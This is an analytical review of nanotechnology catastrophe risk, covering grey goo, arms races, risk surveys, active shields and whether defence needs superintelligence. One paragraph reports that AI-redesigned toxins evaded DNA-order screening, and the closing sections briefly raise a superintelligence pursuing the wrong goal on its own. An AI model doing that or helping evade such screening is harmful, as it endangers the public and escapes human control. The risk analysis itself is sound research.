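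Phoenix gave further reasons in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was then investigating the subject with Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a runaway replicator would need to be mobile and extremely small, carry its own computer, and gather and process its own raw materials. These are difficult engineering problems, and solving them would have no practical use in a factory. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the stronger claim that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident".

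Freitas thought an accident highly unlikely, except in experiments where researchers deliberately try to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on such experiments with physical, non-biological machines, but would have allowed software simulations to continue.

In 1999 and 2000, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing drew up safety guidelines, partly on the model of those that biologists had adopted for genetic engineering. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces them. Together with the precautions that Bostrom lists, they include the following:

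- Avoid self-replication where possible, and otherwise confine it to sealed environments.
- Make replicators dependent on an artificial fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature.
- Send them their instructions by broadcast, so that they cannot copy themselves without the signal.
- Encrypt any stored blueprint in such a way that a copying error makes it useless. A replicator could then not evolve.
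- Give machines a fixed date on which they stop working, and keep records of every replicating system.

The guidelines were voluntary but suggested insurance discounts for organisations that followed them. James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, also wanted funding agencies to require a pledge of adherence. In 2003 the American House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

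Precautions like these could make accidents very rare, but they can't stop a designer from leaving them out on purpose. Phoenix did not think grey goo was the main danger, but he thought somebody would probably try to make it eventually. Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions likewise ranks deliberate misuse first and accidents sixth.

Bostrom also warned that accident and malice may be hard to separate in practice. Engineers can design a nuclear reactor that has no chance of destroying the planet, but countries have also used nuclear technology to build large arsenals and keep them on high alert, which could lead to an accidental war. Armed forces might likewise want nanotechnology for purposes that carry a risk of serious accidents. A government might even make its weapons harder to control, because an enemy has more reason to fear a threat that could get out of hand.

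### Would ecophagy cause extinction?

Ecophagy that ran to completion would kill everyone, since people cannot live without plants. Hunger or heat would probably kill people well before the replicators' last doubling. Replicators could also destroy the biosphere without consuming it, and Bostrom mentions poisoning it, burning it and blocking out sunlight.

Less capable replicators could do great damage without threatening human survival. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. The world's road asphalt weighs only about 0.6% as much as all living things on Earth. Losing the roads would be a disaster, but people could recover from it.

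Extinction therefore requires a far more versatile machine, able to digest nearly every kind of living matter and to work in soil, water and air. Somebody would have to build it on purpose, and defenders would have to fail to stop it. These requirements make ecophagy an unlikely way for the world to end. But unlike most disasters, it would not weaken as it spread, because every successful replicator would add to the attack. If defenders failed to contain it early, there is no obvious reason it would stop while anyone was still alive.

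### War with factory-made weapons

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that nanofactories would lead to war. He did not expect replicating weapons to matter much in such a war. A weapon that spreads by itself endangers the people who release it, and killing an enemy's population achieves little if the enemy's weapons can fight without people. He was more worried about how quickly factories could produce everything else.

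Gubrud used two ideas from the study of nuclear strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by getting ahead of its rival, because each then has a reason to build faster. A crisis is unstable if a country can gain such an advantage by acting first, for example by attacking. He thought nanotechnology would produce both kinds of instability, even between equally matched rivals.

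In Gubrud's scenario for an arms build-up, the basic production machinery might double in as little as 15 minutes, and a country could go from deciding to rearm to exhausting its supplies of matter and energy in about a day. Early systems would be slower. At 15 minutes per doubling, a country that began an hour late would have one-sixteenth as much machinery as its rival. It could catch up once the leader ran out of materials, so the leader would have a reason to use its advantage before then. Phoenix assumed a much slower factory that takes a day to copy itself, but even that could become a billion factories in a month.

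Neither side would know how strong the other was. Governments can count missiles and warships, but strength would depend more on the ability to make weapons, and a country could keep much of its arsenal as designs. Gubrud called such arsenals "virtual". Many of the weapons would also be new and untested, so military planners would have to guess how a war would go. A government that feared the worst might begin rearming just because it could not rule out that its rival had done so.

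The advantage of striking first would be greatest where the two sides' forces mixed, in the oceans and in space near the Earth. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to an enemy weapon. A government could order all its weapons to attack at once, while its opponent's weapons would have to detect the attack and pass on a warning before responding. Large numbers of small sensors might also find missile submarines, which discouraged surprise attack during the Cold War because an enemy could not expect to find them all.

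Gubrud saw a precedent in the arrival of long-range missiles at the end of the 1950s, which cut the warning of an attack to minutes and helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He expected nanotechnology to bring several such changes in quick succession, faster than diplomats could negotiate or intelligence services could understand them. Countries would make more goods for themselves and trade less with each other, which would remove one reason for keeping the peace. Cheap construction in the oceans and in space would also give them new territory to fight over.

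Gubrud thought that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks for some time, but that deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of interceptors and tiny sabotage machines might eventually protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could respond by building more warheads, perhaps hundreds of thousands or even millions. Gubrud did not expect any country to gain a lead large enough to disarm a major nuclear power, but he regarded other countries' fear that one might as the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

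He thought advanced artificial intelligence could cause similar instability even without molecular nanotechnology, because it would run factories and armies without people, who get tired or resist orders. He thought the worst case would be both technologies arriving together.

Phoenix reached similar conclusions at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He told GiveWell that nanofactories would speed up the development of weapons as well as their production, because designers could build and test prototypes on the spot. He thought attacking with weapons made by nanofactories would be much easier than defending against them. Weapons and defences would also change too quickly for governments to rely on the kind of calculation behind nuclear deterrence. A country might therefore attack a rival before the rival acquired the technology, either to destroy its industry or to force it to accept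 very intrusive surveillance.

### Doubts about the arms race

Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, saw some reasons for hope. He observed that people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that petrol might once have sounded like a frightening weapon but did not become a major threat. The petrol comparison is not very reassuring, because petrol gives nobody a decisive advantage over a rival state.

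Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, offered more detailed objections. They wrote that only ten of about 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and that only two of those engaged in an open-ended arms race. They saw no comparable race in biological or chemical weapons. They also argued that most states now want precise weapons that do limited damage, and would use nanofactories mainly to make those. Cheaper precision weapons might lead nuclear powers to give up some of their warheads.

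This is a good argument against treating an arms race as inevitable, but it does not fully answer Gubrud. He thought cost was one of the main reasons other countries had not tried to match American military spending, and nanofactories would remove much of that cost. Precise weapons also do not remove the advantage of striking first, since a surprise attack on an enemy's forces requires precision. As Umbrello and Baum acknowledged, governments are more likely to use such weapons than nuclear ones.

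The outcome probably depends on how quickly production could grow. If a new factory took months to build and needed specialised materials, rivals would have time to notice and negotiate, and this would look like an ordinary arms race. Gubrud's conclusions follow much more readily if production doubles in minutes or hours, but no experiment has yet come close to showing that it could.

Umbrello and Baum were more concerned about hostile small states and terrorist groups, which could use nanofactories to make powerful, easily hidden arsenals. But they also expected nanotechnology to improve surveillance, and they pointed out that few groups want to destroy the world. They tentatively judged the overall military effect to be beneficial, though they admitted that the benefits and harms might cancel out.

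### Could a war be an existential catastrophe?

War is a less direct path to extinction than ecophagy. The number of weapons stops growing when a nanofactory's owners stop making them, and governments usually fight to win rather than to kill everyone. Some countries might stay out of the war, and some people would probably survive even in those that took part. A war could kill billions and still not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

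Bostrom nevertheless thought an arms race of the kind Gubrud described could end in "global terminal destruction". Nuclear weapons are the most plausible means. Gubrud imagined countries using nanofactories to build far more warheads, and also to build bombs designed to spread radioactivity over whole regions, partly because radiation damages very small machines. A war fought with these weapons could do much more lasting harm to farming and the climate than one fought with existing arsenals. If most of the fighting were automatic, it might also continue after the governments that began it no longer existed. Neither outcome would make extinction certain, and nobody has modelled wars on this scale.

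A war could also be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. Umbrello and Baum discuss Bostrom's suggestion that nanotechnology might allow a hostile group to set up an oppressive world government and keep control through surveillance. With no foreign rival to overthrow it, such a government might last indefinitely and permanently reduce what humanity could achieve. The economist Bryan Caplan thought this unlikely as long as enough other groups also had the technology, but Gubrud expected war in that same situation, when several rivals have the technology at once.

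War seems more likely than ecophagy to cause a catastrophe, since it needs simpler machines and more common motives. Ecophagy seems more likely to cause extinction if it begins. A single probability for "nanotechnology risk" therefore leaves out how the two differ in likelihood and severity.

### How likely did people think it was?

The best-known estimates come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey of people who attended the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. The table gives a selection of the participants' median estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100.

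| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

Participants put the chance of extinction by nanotechnology weapons at 5%, the same as for superintelligent AI and ten times as high as for a nanotechnology accident. They thought nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons were equally likely to kill a billion people, but that nanotechnology weapons were five times as likely to kill everyone. Participants were not asked whether the weapons would replicate, so the 5% could include deliberate ecophagy as well as war.

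These numbers deserve little weight. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to worry about them more than other experts do, and the programme included a talk on molecular manufacturing by Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder. The report omits the number of respondents and excludes blank answers, although some of these might have meant zero, and counting them as such would have lowered the medians. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt" and listed several biases that might have affected them, including the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question divides a danger into separate parts.

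The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for nanotechnology weapons but only 4% for all wars. Both medians could be sensible if participants were thinking of terrorists rather than armies using the weapons, but they more likely had not checked their own answers for consistency.

Another difficulty is that the estimates combine the chance that anyone will build the technology with the chance that it will then kill everyone. To reach the survey's 5%, someone who sees a 25% chance of dangerous nanofactories before 2100 would have to think that, if they arrive, the chance of extinction is 20%. That seems high for war, given how many people would have to die, and for ecophagy, since the nanofactory is only the first of several machines an attacker would need.

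Ten years after the survey, Umbrello and Baum declined to quantify the technology's military effects because they considered them too complex and ambiguous. The survey's participants also answered when some advocates still expected nanofactories within a decade. Anyone answering today would know that those forecasts had failed, and would be estimating the risk over a period 18 years shorter.

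## Is attack easier than defence?

The claim that attack is easier, and that a period of vulnerability would follow, comes largely from one short passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He wrote only that the weapon "seems considerably easier to develop" than the defence. He expected that keeping the technology out of the wrong hands during that period would be difficult because nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can recognise.

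Bostrom did not explain how he had compared the two tasks, although the question had interested him for years. In August 1997 he asked a mailing list whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. He wrote that Drexler believed nanotechnology and intelligent life could coexist stably, and that he tended to agree but feared civilisation might have to "tunnel" through an impossible region to reach that state. Freitas's 2000 paper was an answer of sorts, and a fairly optimistic one. Bostrom cited it in his passage on deliberate misuse but did not discuss its figures on defence.

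Even if the weapon is easier to develop, a shield could come first if more people work on it or they start earlier. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's view that grey goo has essentially no military or commercial value and only limited value to terrorists, though blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists might want it. Governments would have a strong reason to pay for a shield. But they could not finish one before molecular nanotechnology existed, because most of the shield's parts would be nanomachines, and by then an attacker might have the same tools.

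### Why the attacker might win

An attacker needs only one design that works, while a defender has to cope with every design an attacker might choose. In biology, for example, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected, and Bostrom notes that it also killed half of the vaccinated ones. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala et al., 2024) warns about bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems recognise many threats by the shape of their molecules, so this one change could defeat many defences at once.

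The defence also has to be in place before the attack, nearly everywhere an attack could begin. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes an attack in which a small number of replicators first spread through the world's living matter without multiplying much. Each could then multiply into a thousand trillion in about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. A government that began designing a shield when the doublings started could not finish it in time.

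A third reason is that a single failure of the defence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Joy compared nanotechnological shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that a shield for the whole country was "nonsense". A few per cent of a nuclear arsenal would still destroy many cities. A shield against replicators would have to be even more reliable, because one replicator that escaped could replace all those the shield had destroyed.

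Finally, there may be little for inspectors to look for. Joy argued that people could misuse nanotechnology without large facilities or rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would be enough. This is too strong for the first attacker, who would have to solve the very difficult engineering problems of an omnivorous replicator, but more convincing for later attackers who can copy the design. Similarly, people who release computer viruses often could not have written them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer whose free software let users create a new malicious program by naming it and ticking a few boxes.

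Some people in the same 1997 mailing-list discussions found these reasons very persuasive. Yudkowsky thought a well-defended city might survive even a nuclear attack on the replicators around it, but he also thought it possible that hostile replicators win on every planet where someone builds them. He proposed moving everyone into separate space colonies before releasing nanotechnology to the world. Another participant pointed out that if destruction is easier than creation, this should also help anyone trying to destroy the replicators.

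### How a shield would work

Drexler's active shield would be a kind of immune system for the biosphere. In *Engines of Creation*, he suggested that engineers could develop it by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory, inventing replicators and improving the defence against them. Freitas and Michael Vassar later wrote a proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a small organisation concerned with existential risks, describing a worldwide defence called the NanoShield. All such plans require a system that can detect replicators, tell them apart from everything else, and destroy or confine them.

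Freitas thought that if both sides had equally good technology, defenders would have three advantages while an attacker's replicators were still multiplying. Defenders could make huge numbers of machines in advance and put them where they might be needed. Their machines could concentrate on fighting, while the replicators also had to reproduce and hide. And disabling a complex machine usually takes less material, energy and skill than building one, just as a small missile can sink a large ship. Once the replicators stopped multiplying and began to destroy things, only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective.

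One of Freitas's examples shows why the timing matters. He calculated how quickly replicators a few thousandths of a millimetre across, carrying enough fuel to drill through tissue, could kill a person they had infested. About five trillion could do it in one second, while a hundred million, weighing about a milligram, would need some 60 years. Defenders who found the infestation at the smaller size would therefore have plenty of time, provided the machines did not multiply further.

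**Detection.** Some of the equipment already exists. Freitas recommended using satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface for unexplained heat. He also considered replicators that could grow on the seabed, feeding on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, before attacking life on land. Ordinary instruments could detect a warming of one degree in the 100 metres of water above the seabed. He calculated that replicators spread over the whole seabed would cause this much warming when they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total and had used less than a billionth of the available carbon. More efficient replicators would be harder to detect. If each released a tenth as much heat, ten times as many could grow before causing the same warming.

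Finding a smaller outbreak would mean looking for the replicators themselves. The yearly inspection of cells that Finney criticised would use about 10<sup>21</sup> machines, each spending 100 seconds on a cell. The machines would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power, about 0.1% of what humanity used in 2000. A replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds would have roughly one chance in 300,000 of being inspected before it made a copy. The machines would therefore probably not find a replicator until there were a few hundred thousand, which together would weigh far less than a grain of sand.

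This would be an excellent warning, but it depends on where the attacker hides. Freitas left out bacteria, which he assumed to make up about half of all living matter. Replicators that grew among bacteria in the soil might escape the inspectors until there were many more of them.

**Identification.** The inspectors would also need to be right almost every time. Earth has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> non-bacterial cells, so even a false alarm for only one cell in 10<sup>20</sup> would mean three million false alarms a year. Freitas recognised the difficulty and wanted research on ways to distinguish friendly machines from hostile ones. On the seabed, the inspectors would have to distinguish replicators from viruses, bacteria and plankton of similar sizes. An attacker would presumably also try to disguise replicators as one of these or as part of the shield.

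**Response.** After an alarm, the defending machines would have to destroy replicators faster than the replicators could multiply. Freitas expressed this as a simple condition:

M<sub>d</sub> ≥ (t / τ) M<sub>r</sub>

If a defending machine needs ten seconds to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass to stop the replicator population growing.

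Freitas expected t to be much shorter than τ. This is plausible when replicators are crowded together, but when they are rare, a defender will spend nearly all its time searching. The yearly inspection would find only about one replicator in 300,000 before it made a copy, so it could not contain an outbreak alone. It would have to call in a much larger force quickly, because ten doublings take only 17 minutes and multiply the number of replicators by a thousand.

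Freitas's most detailed response is to replicators that float in the air and block sunlight. A million launch sites, about one for every town, would each release 88 kilograms of machines that could not copy themselves. Each machine would carry a piece of extremely fine net, and together they would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. With only a few hours' warning, the sky would be completely dark long before the sweep was over, but people could survive a few dark days. Because the replicators depend on sunlight, they would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another, and the nets could catch up.

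The sweep would still leave some replicators behind. Freitas estimated that when the Sun had dimmed by 1%, each bird would have about 40 of them in its lungs and air sacs, and each person about 10,000. Unless the defenders removed these too, the attack could begin again. The net would also have to avoid harming birds and insects.

Freitas's calculations make a good case that a shield is physically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody could build one in time. He assumed that the defenders already had machines that could move through every kind of living tissue, recognise an unfamiliar enemy and work together across the world, and nobody has designed such machines in detail. The attacker's machine is also far beyond present technology, but it has to do fewer things and needs to work only once.

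### Could the shield become the danger?

Joy thought a nanotechnological shield might attack the biosphere, as the human immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that nothing could prevent this. When Freitas's paper appeared, Joy replied that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Even some nanotechnology enthusiasts were uneasy. A writer for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal", although he admitted that he had struggled to think of a better one and that his own alternative was, in its way, insane.

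The usual reply is that a shield need not self-replicate. Freitas wanted defenders to build their machines in factories and avoid self-replication where possible. A faulty machine of this kind could do local harm, but it could not spread by reproducing, as a disease or a replicator does.

This removes the worst version of Joy's objection, but a fixed number of machines could still be dangerous. Freitas proposed protecting each person with about 100 billion machines that would circulate in the body and inspect every cell once a day. By his formula for hostile replicators, that many machines could kill the person in about 40 minutes if they carried the same drills and fuel as the replicators. Inspectors would not need drills, but the machines that respond to an alarm would need some way to destroy things. Somebody who took control of them, or a fault in their shared software, could turn them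 against the people they were protecting.

Human supervision would help only up to a point, because if replicators can double every 100 seconds, people would not have time to consider each alarm. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests a graduated response like the one used for fires, where an extinguisher deals with a burning pan, sprinklers protect a building, and aircraft are sent only to the largest forest fires. A shield could likewise act automatically against a tiny outbreak but wait for a human decision before doing anything that might damage a large area. An attacker could exploit this delay by starting many outbreaks at once, but the shield's ordinary mistakes would do far less harm.

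Another precaution would be to have more than one shield. In the discussion that prompted Bostrom's question in 1997, the researcher Anders Sandberg recommended several shields, each slightly different, so that no single weakness would defeat them all. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* also describes "multipolar" active shields. Having several owners would make it harder for one government to use a shield to rule everyone else. But each additional shield could also malfunction or mistake another shield for an attacker. The owners could require several shields to agree before any of them took drastic action, but the shields would then be slower to stop a replicator that only one of them could recognise.

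Joy's objection is therefore a good reason to limit what a shield can do without permission, but it does not show that every shield would be as dangerous as the replicators. Joy later sounded more favourable to defence. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he said in 2003 that dangerous technologies "won't stop themselves" and that people should do what they could to give "the good guys a head start".

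### Does the balance depend on spending?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that a technology's offence-defence balance can change as both sides invest more, whereas much of this debate treats it as fixed. They studied simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software. In both, growing investment helps the attacker at first but the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can find a gap. If both armies grow, the defender may eventually have enough soldiers to leave no gaps.

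A made-up example shows why it can happen with software. Suppose a program has N hidden flaws, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only a flaw that it has found and the defender has missed. The chance of this is p(1 − p) for each flaw, so the chance that the attacker has at least one it can use is 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]<sup>N</sup>.

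| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds, 10 flaws | Attacker succeeds, 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | over 99% |
| 10% | 61% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 10% |

With ten flaws, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds about half of them, after which it helps the defender. With 1,000 flaws, the defender is almost certain to lose unless it can find nearly all of them.

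A shield's flaws would be the replicator designs it fails to recognise. If it works from a list of known designs, it might miss a practically unlimited number of others, and more spending might not help much. But every replicator has to take in material, use energy and produce copies. A shield that looked for these activities would not need to know the design, so it would have far fewer gaps to close. This suggests that the defence would improve more by learning to recognise replication in general than by collecting examples. The approach could still fail, because an attacker could make the signs faint or imitate a bacterium.

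Recent work on biological security gives some evidence about how such contests go in practice. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous orders. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. After its developers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. This was a large gain for a modest effort, and it came before any known attack of this kind. But a 3% failure rate could be disastrous for a replicator, even if it might be acceptable for a toxin, which cannot reproduce.

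Defenders could also outspend attackers. A group that wants to destroy the biosphere would probably be small and secretive, while a shield could have the support of most of the world's governments. This advantage would be greatest if governments paid for the shield before an attack, but they often neglect dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. Defenders are therefore likely to be at their weakest early on, when a few people can make a replicator and nobody has deployed many sensors or defending machines. Bostrom's period of vulnerability most plausibly describes those years. Whether that period would end depends on how many ways there are to evade a shield, which nobody knows.

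### Replicators and other weapons

The argument that one breach is enough applies mainly to replicators. If a defence stops 97% of an enemy's drones, the remaining 3% will do limited damage and cannot replace those that were lost. Nuclear warheads are an exception because even a few can destroy cities, though they do not multiply either. A defence against ordinary weapons also does not have to cover the whole planet before the attack, because the weapons that get through will not multiply. Governments can protect the most important places first and keep some forces in reserve.

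But defenders against replicators have some advantages they would lack in a war. An outbreak may begin with a tiny number of machines, so defenders who find it early can vastly outnumber them. The replicators also have to feed and multiply in the open, where they produce heat and leave traces. A hostile government, by contrast, could make its weapons inside its own factories and release them only when it had enough. Preparation would then help the attacker as much as the defender, and the attacker would choose when to strike.

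The lack of distinctive materials is a greater problem for other weapons than for replicators. A nanofactory that makes farm machinery might be able to make missiles with different software, so inspectors could not tell a weapons plant from an ordinary one by looking at the equipment. An omnivorous replicator has almost no peaceful use, so inspectors who found somebody designing or testing one would have little doubt about its purpose.

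Ordinary weapons might also arrive sooner than replicators. Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, wrote in 2004 that weapon systems would be easier to build than self-replicating machines and more likely to attract investment. An active shield against replicators would do little to stop ordinary weapons. It might even make war more likely, if a government that felt safe behind it became more willing to attack. Bostrom recognised part of this problem when he wrote that an arms race between states would remain a danger even if defences against a limited attack came first.

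## Does an adequate defence require greater-than-human intelligence?

A shield against replicators would have to recognise machines that nobody had seen before, act before they multiplied too far, and stay out of the hands of anyone who would misuse it. People who think such a shield needs superintelligence usually have one of these difficulties in mind, but they seldom say which. They may mean that a shield able to cope with every possible attack is too hard for human engineers to design (the design reading), that people might build a shield but would decide too slowly to run it (the speed reading), or that people might build and run one but could not safely trust any human institution to own it (the governance reading).

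### Where the claim comes from

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected that whichever country or alliance first built assemblers would gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. That leader might also have automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than people. If it could use them for a year, it could put a million years' worth of engineering into its shields. Drexler thought this might be enough to explore the limits of the possible and build "a reliable shield against all physically possible threats".

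Drexler was saying that very fast engineering might be sufficient for a shield, not that it was necessary. He had other reasons for optimism, such as cells' success in using molecular machines to fight viruses over a billion years. He wrote that the outcome of an open arms race between powers that all had assemblers would be hard to predict, but he expected the leading power to prevent one by using its strength to stop rivals from catching up. The shield would then face only attackers who had gathered their resources in secret. His confidence therefore depended on a military monopoly as well as on fast engineering.

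Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim. In January 1999 Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he thought military replicators would "win every single time". According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he forecast in the same year that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more. On 13 January 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology "that doesn't end in a short war", and described AI as the only path to survival. He expressed the chance of survival as a product:

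P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first builders succeed)

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that is reliably benevolent. The formula leaves out the possibility that nanotechnology comes first and people survive, so it assumes the short-war claim without supporting it. The only analysis of the subject that Yudkowsky considered even halfway sane was Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and war. But Gubrud was mainly concerned with rival governments and their factories, and his argument is little help in judging whether engineers could design a shield against replicators. The failure of the 1999 forecast doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody built the technology in those years.

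If military replicators always win, neither people nor a superintelligence could build a working shield. A superintelligence could only prevent anyone from making the replicators. Yudkowsky hoped to build a guardian AI, which he called a "Sysop". His case for AI therefore fits the governance reading better than the design reading.

Bostrom claimed less than either of them in 2002, only that superintelligence would shorten the period of vulnerability. A simple model shows why. Suppose the weapon takes W years of research at the human pace, the defence takes D years, and a superintelligence does research r times as fast. If manufacture and deployment take no time, the period of vulnerability in years is:

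(D − W) / r

At a hundred times the human pace, a gap of 20 years would shrink to about ten weeks. Humans alone would still finish the defence, but they would need to survive for 20 years first. Bostrom also wanted to promote other technologies that could help them survive, including surveillance and ways of making people more intelligent, partly because these would make regulation easier to enforce.

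### Is a shield too hard for people to design?

Designers would not have to foresee every replicator if their shield could recognise replication in general. The human immune system fights germs it has never encountered, and no intelligent engineer designed it. Drexler concluded from examples like this that people can evolve good designs without being reliably good designers, as long as they are patient and good at testing and tinkering.

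Drexler suggested several ways to gain the time that a patient approach needs. The leading power could give the public limited assemblers, which would make houses, cars or computers but could not copy themselves without restriction or be reprogrammed without special tools. Scientists who needed freely programmable assemblers would use sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb. Each would have a working space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors and a charge that would destroy the contents if anyone broke in. Information could leave the laboratory, but machines could not. Engineers and hobbyists could then run Drexler's laboratory arms race safely. The leading power could also destroy its records of how it had built the first assemblers.

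Drexler regarded these measures as delaying tactics, since somebody else would eventually repeat the work. They would also work only if the first builders could keep their methods secret. If most of the research were already public, as in Bostrom's scenario, destroying the records would achieve little.

If the delay is short, the speed of engineering becomes more important. A system a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking every 32 seconds, but some of the work would not speed up. To find out whether a shield harms soil over a growing season, for example, somebody has to wait for a growing season. Suppose that a share s of the work, measured by how long it would take people, has to proceed at its ordinary pace. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

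1 / [s + (1 − s) / 1,000,000]

| Share of work that cannot speed up | Engineering completed in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 years |
| 0.01% | about 9,900 years |
| 1% | about 100 years |
| 10% | about 10 years |

Drexler's sealed laboratories would keep this share low, because very small machines move quickly and many experiments could run at once. But he also wanted to test promising shields in Earthlike environments in space, where plants and animals would still grow at their normal speed. A million-year lead therefore seems far too optimistic. A hundred-year lead would still be very valuable, but human engineers could in principle do the same work in a century, or sooner if there were more of them. The design reading then becomes a claim about how long people have, rather than about what they could ever understand.

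### Does fast engineering need general intelligence?

A program can be much better than people at one kind of design and useless at everything else. Drexler mentioned EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had developed successful fleets for a naval-warfare game. Drexler wanted shield designers to turn their own problem into a similar game. He also described a proposed system called an Agora, in which many independent programs would sell services to one another. Most would be simple specialists, some suggesting changes to a design and others analysing those changes. Because the programs would have many authors and run on many machines, no group could easily take control of the whole system.

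Readers have interpreted Drexler's plan differently. In 2001 John Marlow, who later published a novel about nanotechnology, took the active shield to be an AI with weapons superior to all others. Michael Butler, another member of the mailing list, replied that Drexler had written about "AI systems" in the plural and that not all AI is superintelligent. He added that in some situations "smart enough is possibly much safer than too smart".

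Drexler's later work supports Butler's interpretation. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) describes his proposals for applying very capable AI to particular problems without creating a single agent with general intelligence. Drexler expanded on the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that AI could develop as a growing collection of services that each perform a limited task, and that even the work of improving AI could be divided up in this way. For a shield, one service might propose sensors, another might search for replicators that could evade them, and a third might check the results, without any of them needing long-term goals of its own.

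There are two main objections. The first is that people or an AI must still combine the results and judge whether the whole shield is safe. People may become the slowest part of the project, while an AI that does this starts to look like the general system that Drexler wanted to avoid. The second objection is that a collection of services able to outperform people in every field would arguably itself be a superintelligence.

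The second objection is partly a dispute about words, but the difference matters for safety. Bostrom worries that a badly programmed superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal with great skill. A set of limited services could also do harm, especially if people misused it, but it would be less likely to do harm by pursuing a goal of its own. If such services are enough, a shield may not require a superhuman agent, even if it requires superhuman engineering.

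### Are people too slow?

Drexler's imaginary replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds. If a government took a day to respond, one replicator would become about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after about 86 doublings. If each had the mass Freitas estimates for the smallest possible replicator, together they would weigh about 130,000 tonnes. This is about a ten-millionth of the mass of replicators that could be made from the carbon in living matter. If nothing slowed replication, 23 more doublings would make up the difference in a little over six hours.

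If waste heat slowed the replicators as much as Freitas calculated, governments would have weeks or months to meet and plan, although they would already be facing a huge outbreak. If the replicators were more efficient, governments might have only days.

A day is also slow for an emergency service. If a duty officer took 15 minutes to approve a counterattack, replicators multiplying at Drexler's rate would not yet have doubled. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would double nine times in those 15 minutes, and the outbreak would grow to about 500 times its size. Whether people are too slow therefore depends on how fast the replicators multiply and on whether governments have authorised someone to act.

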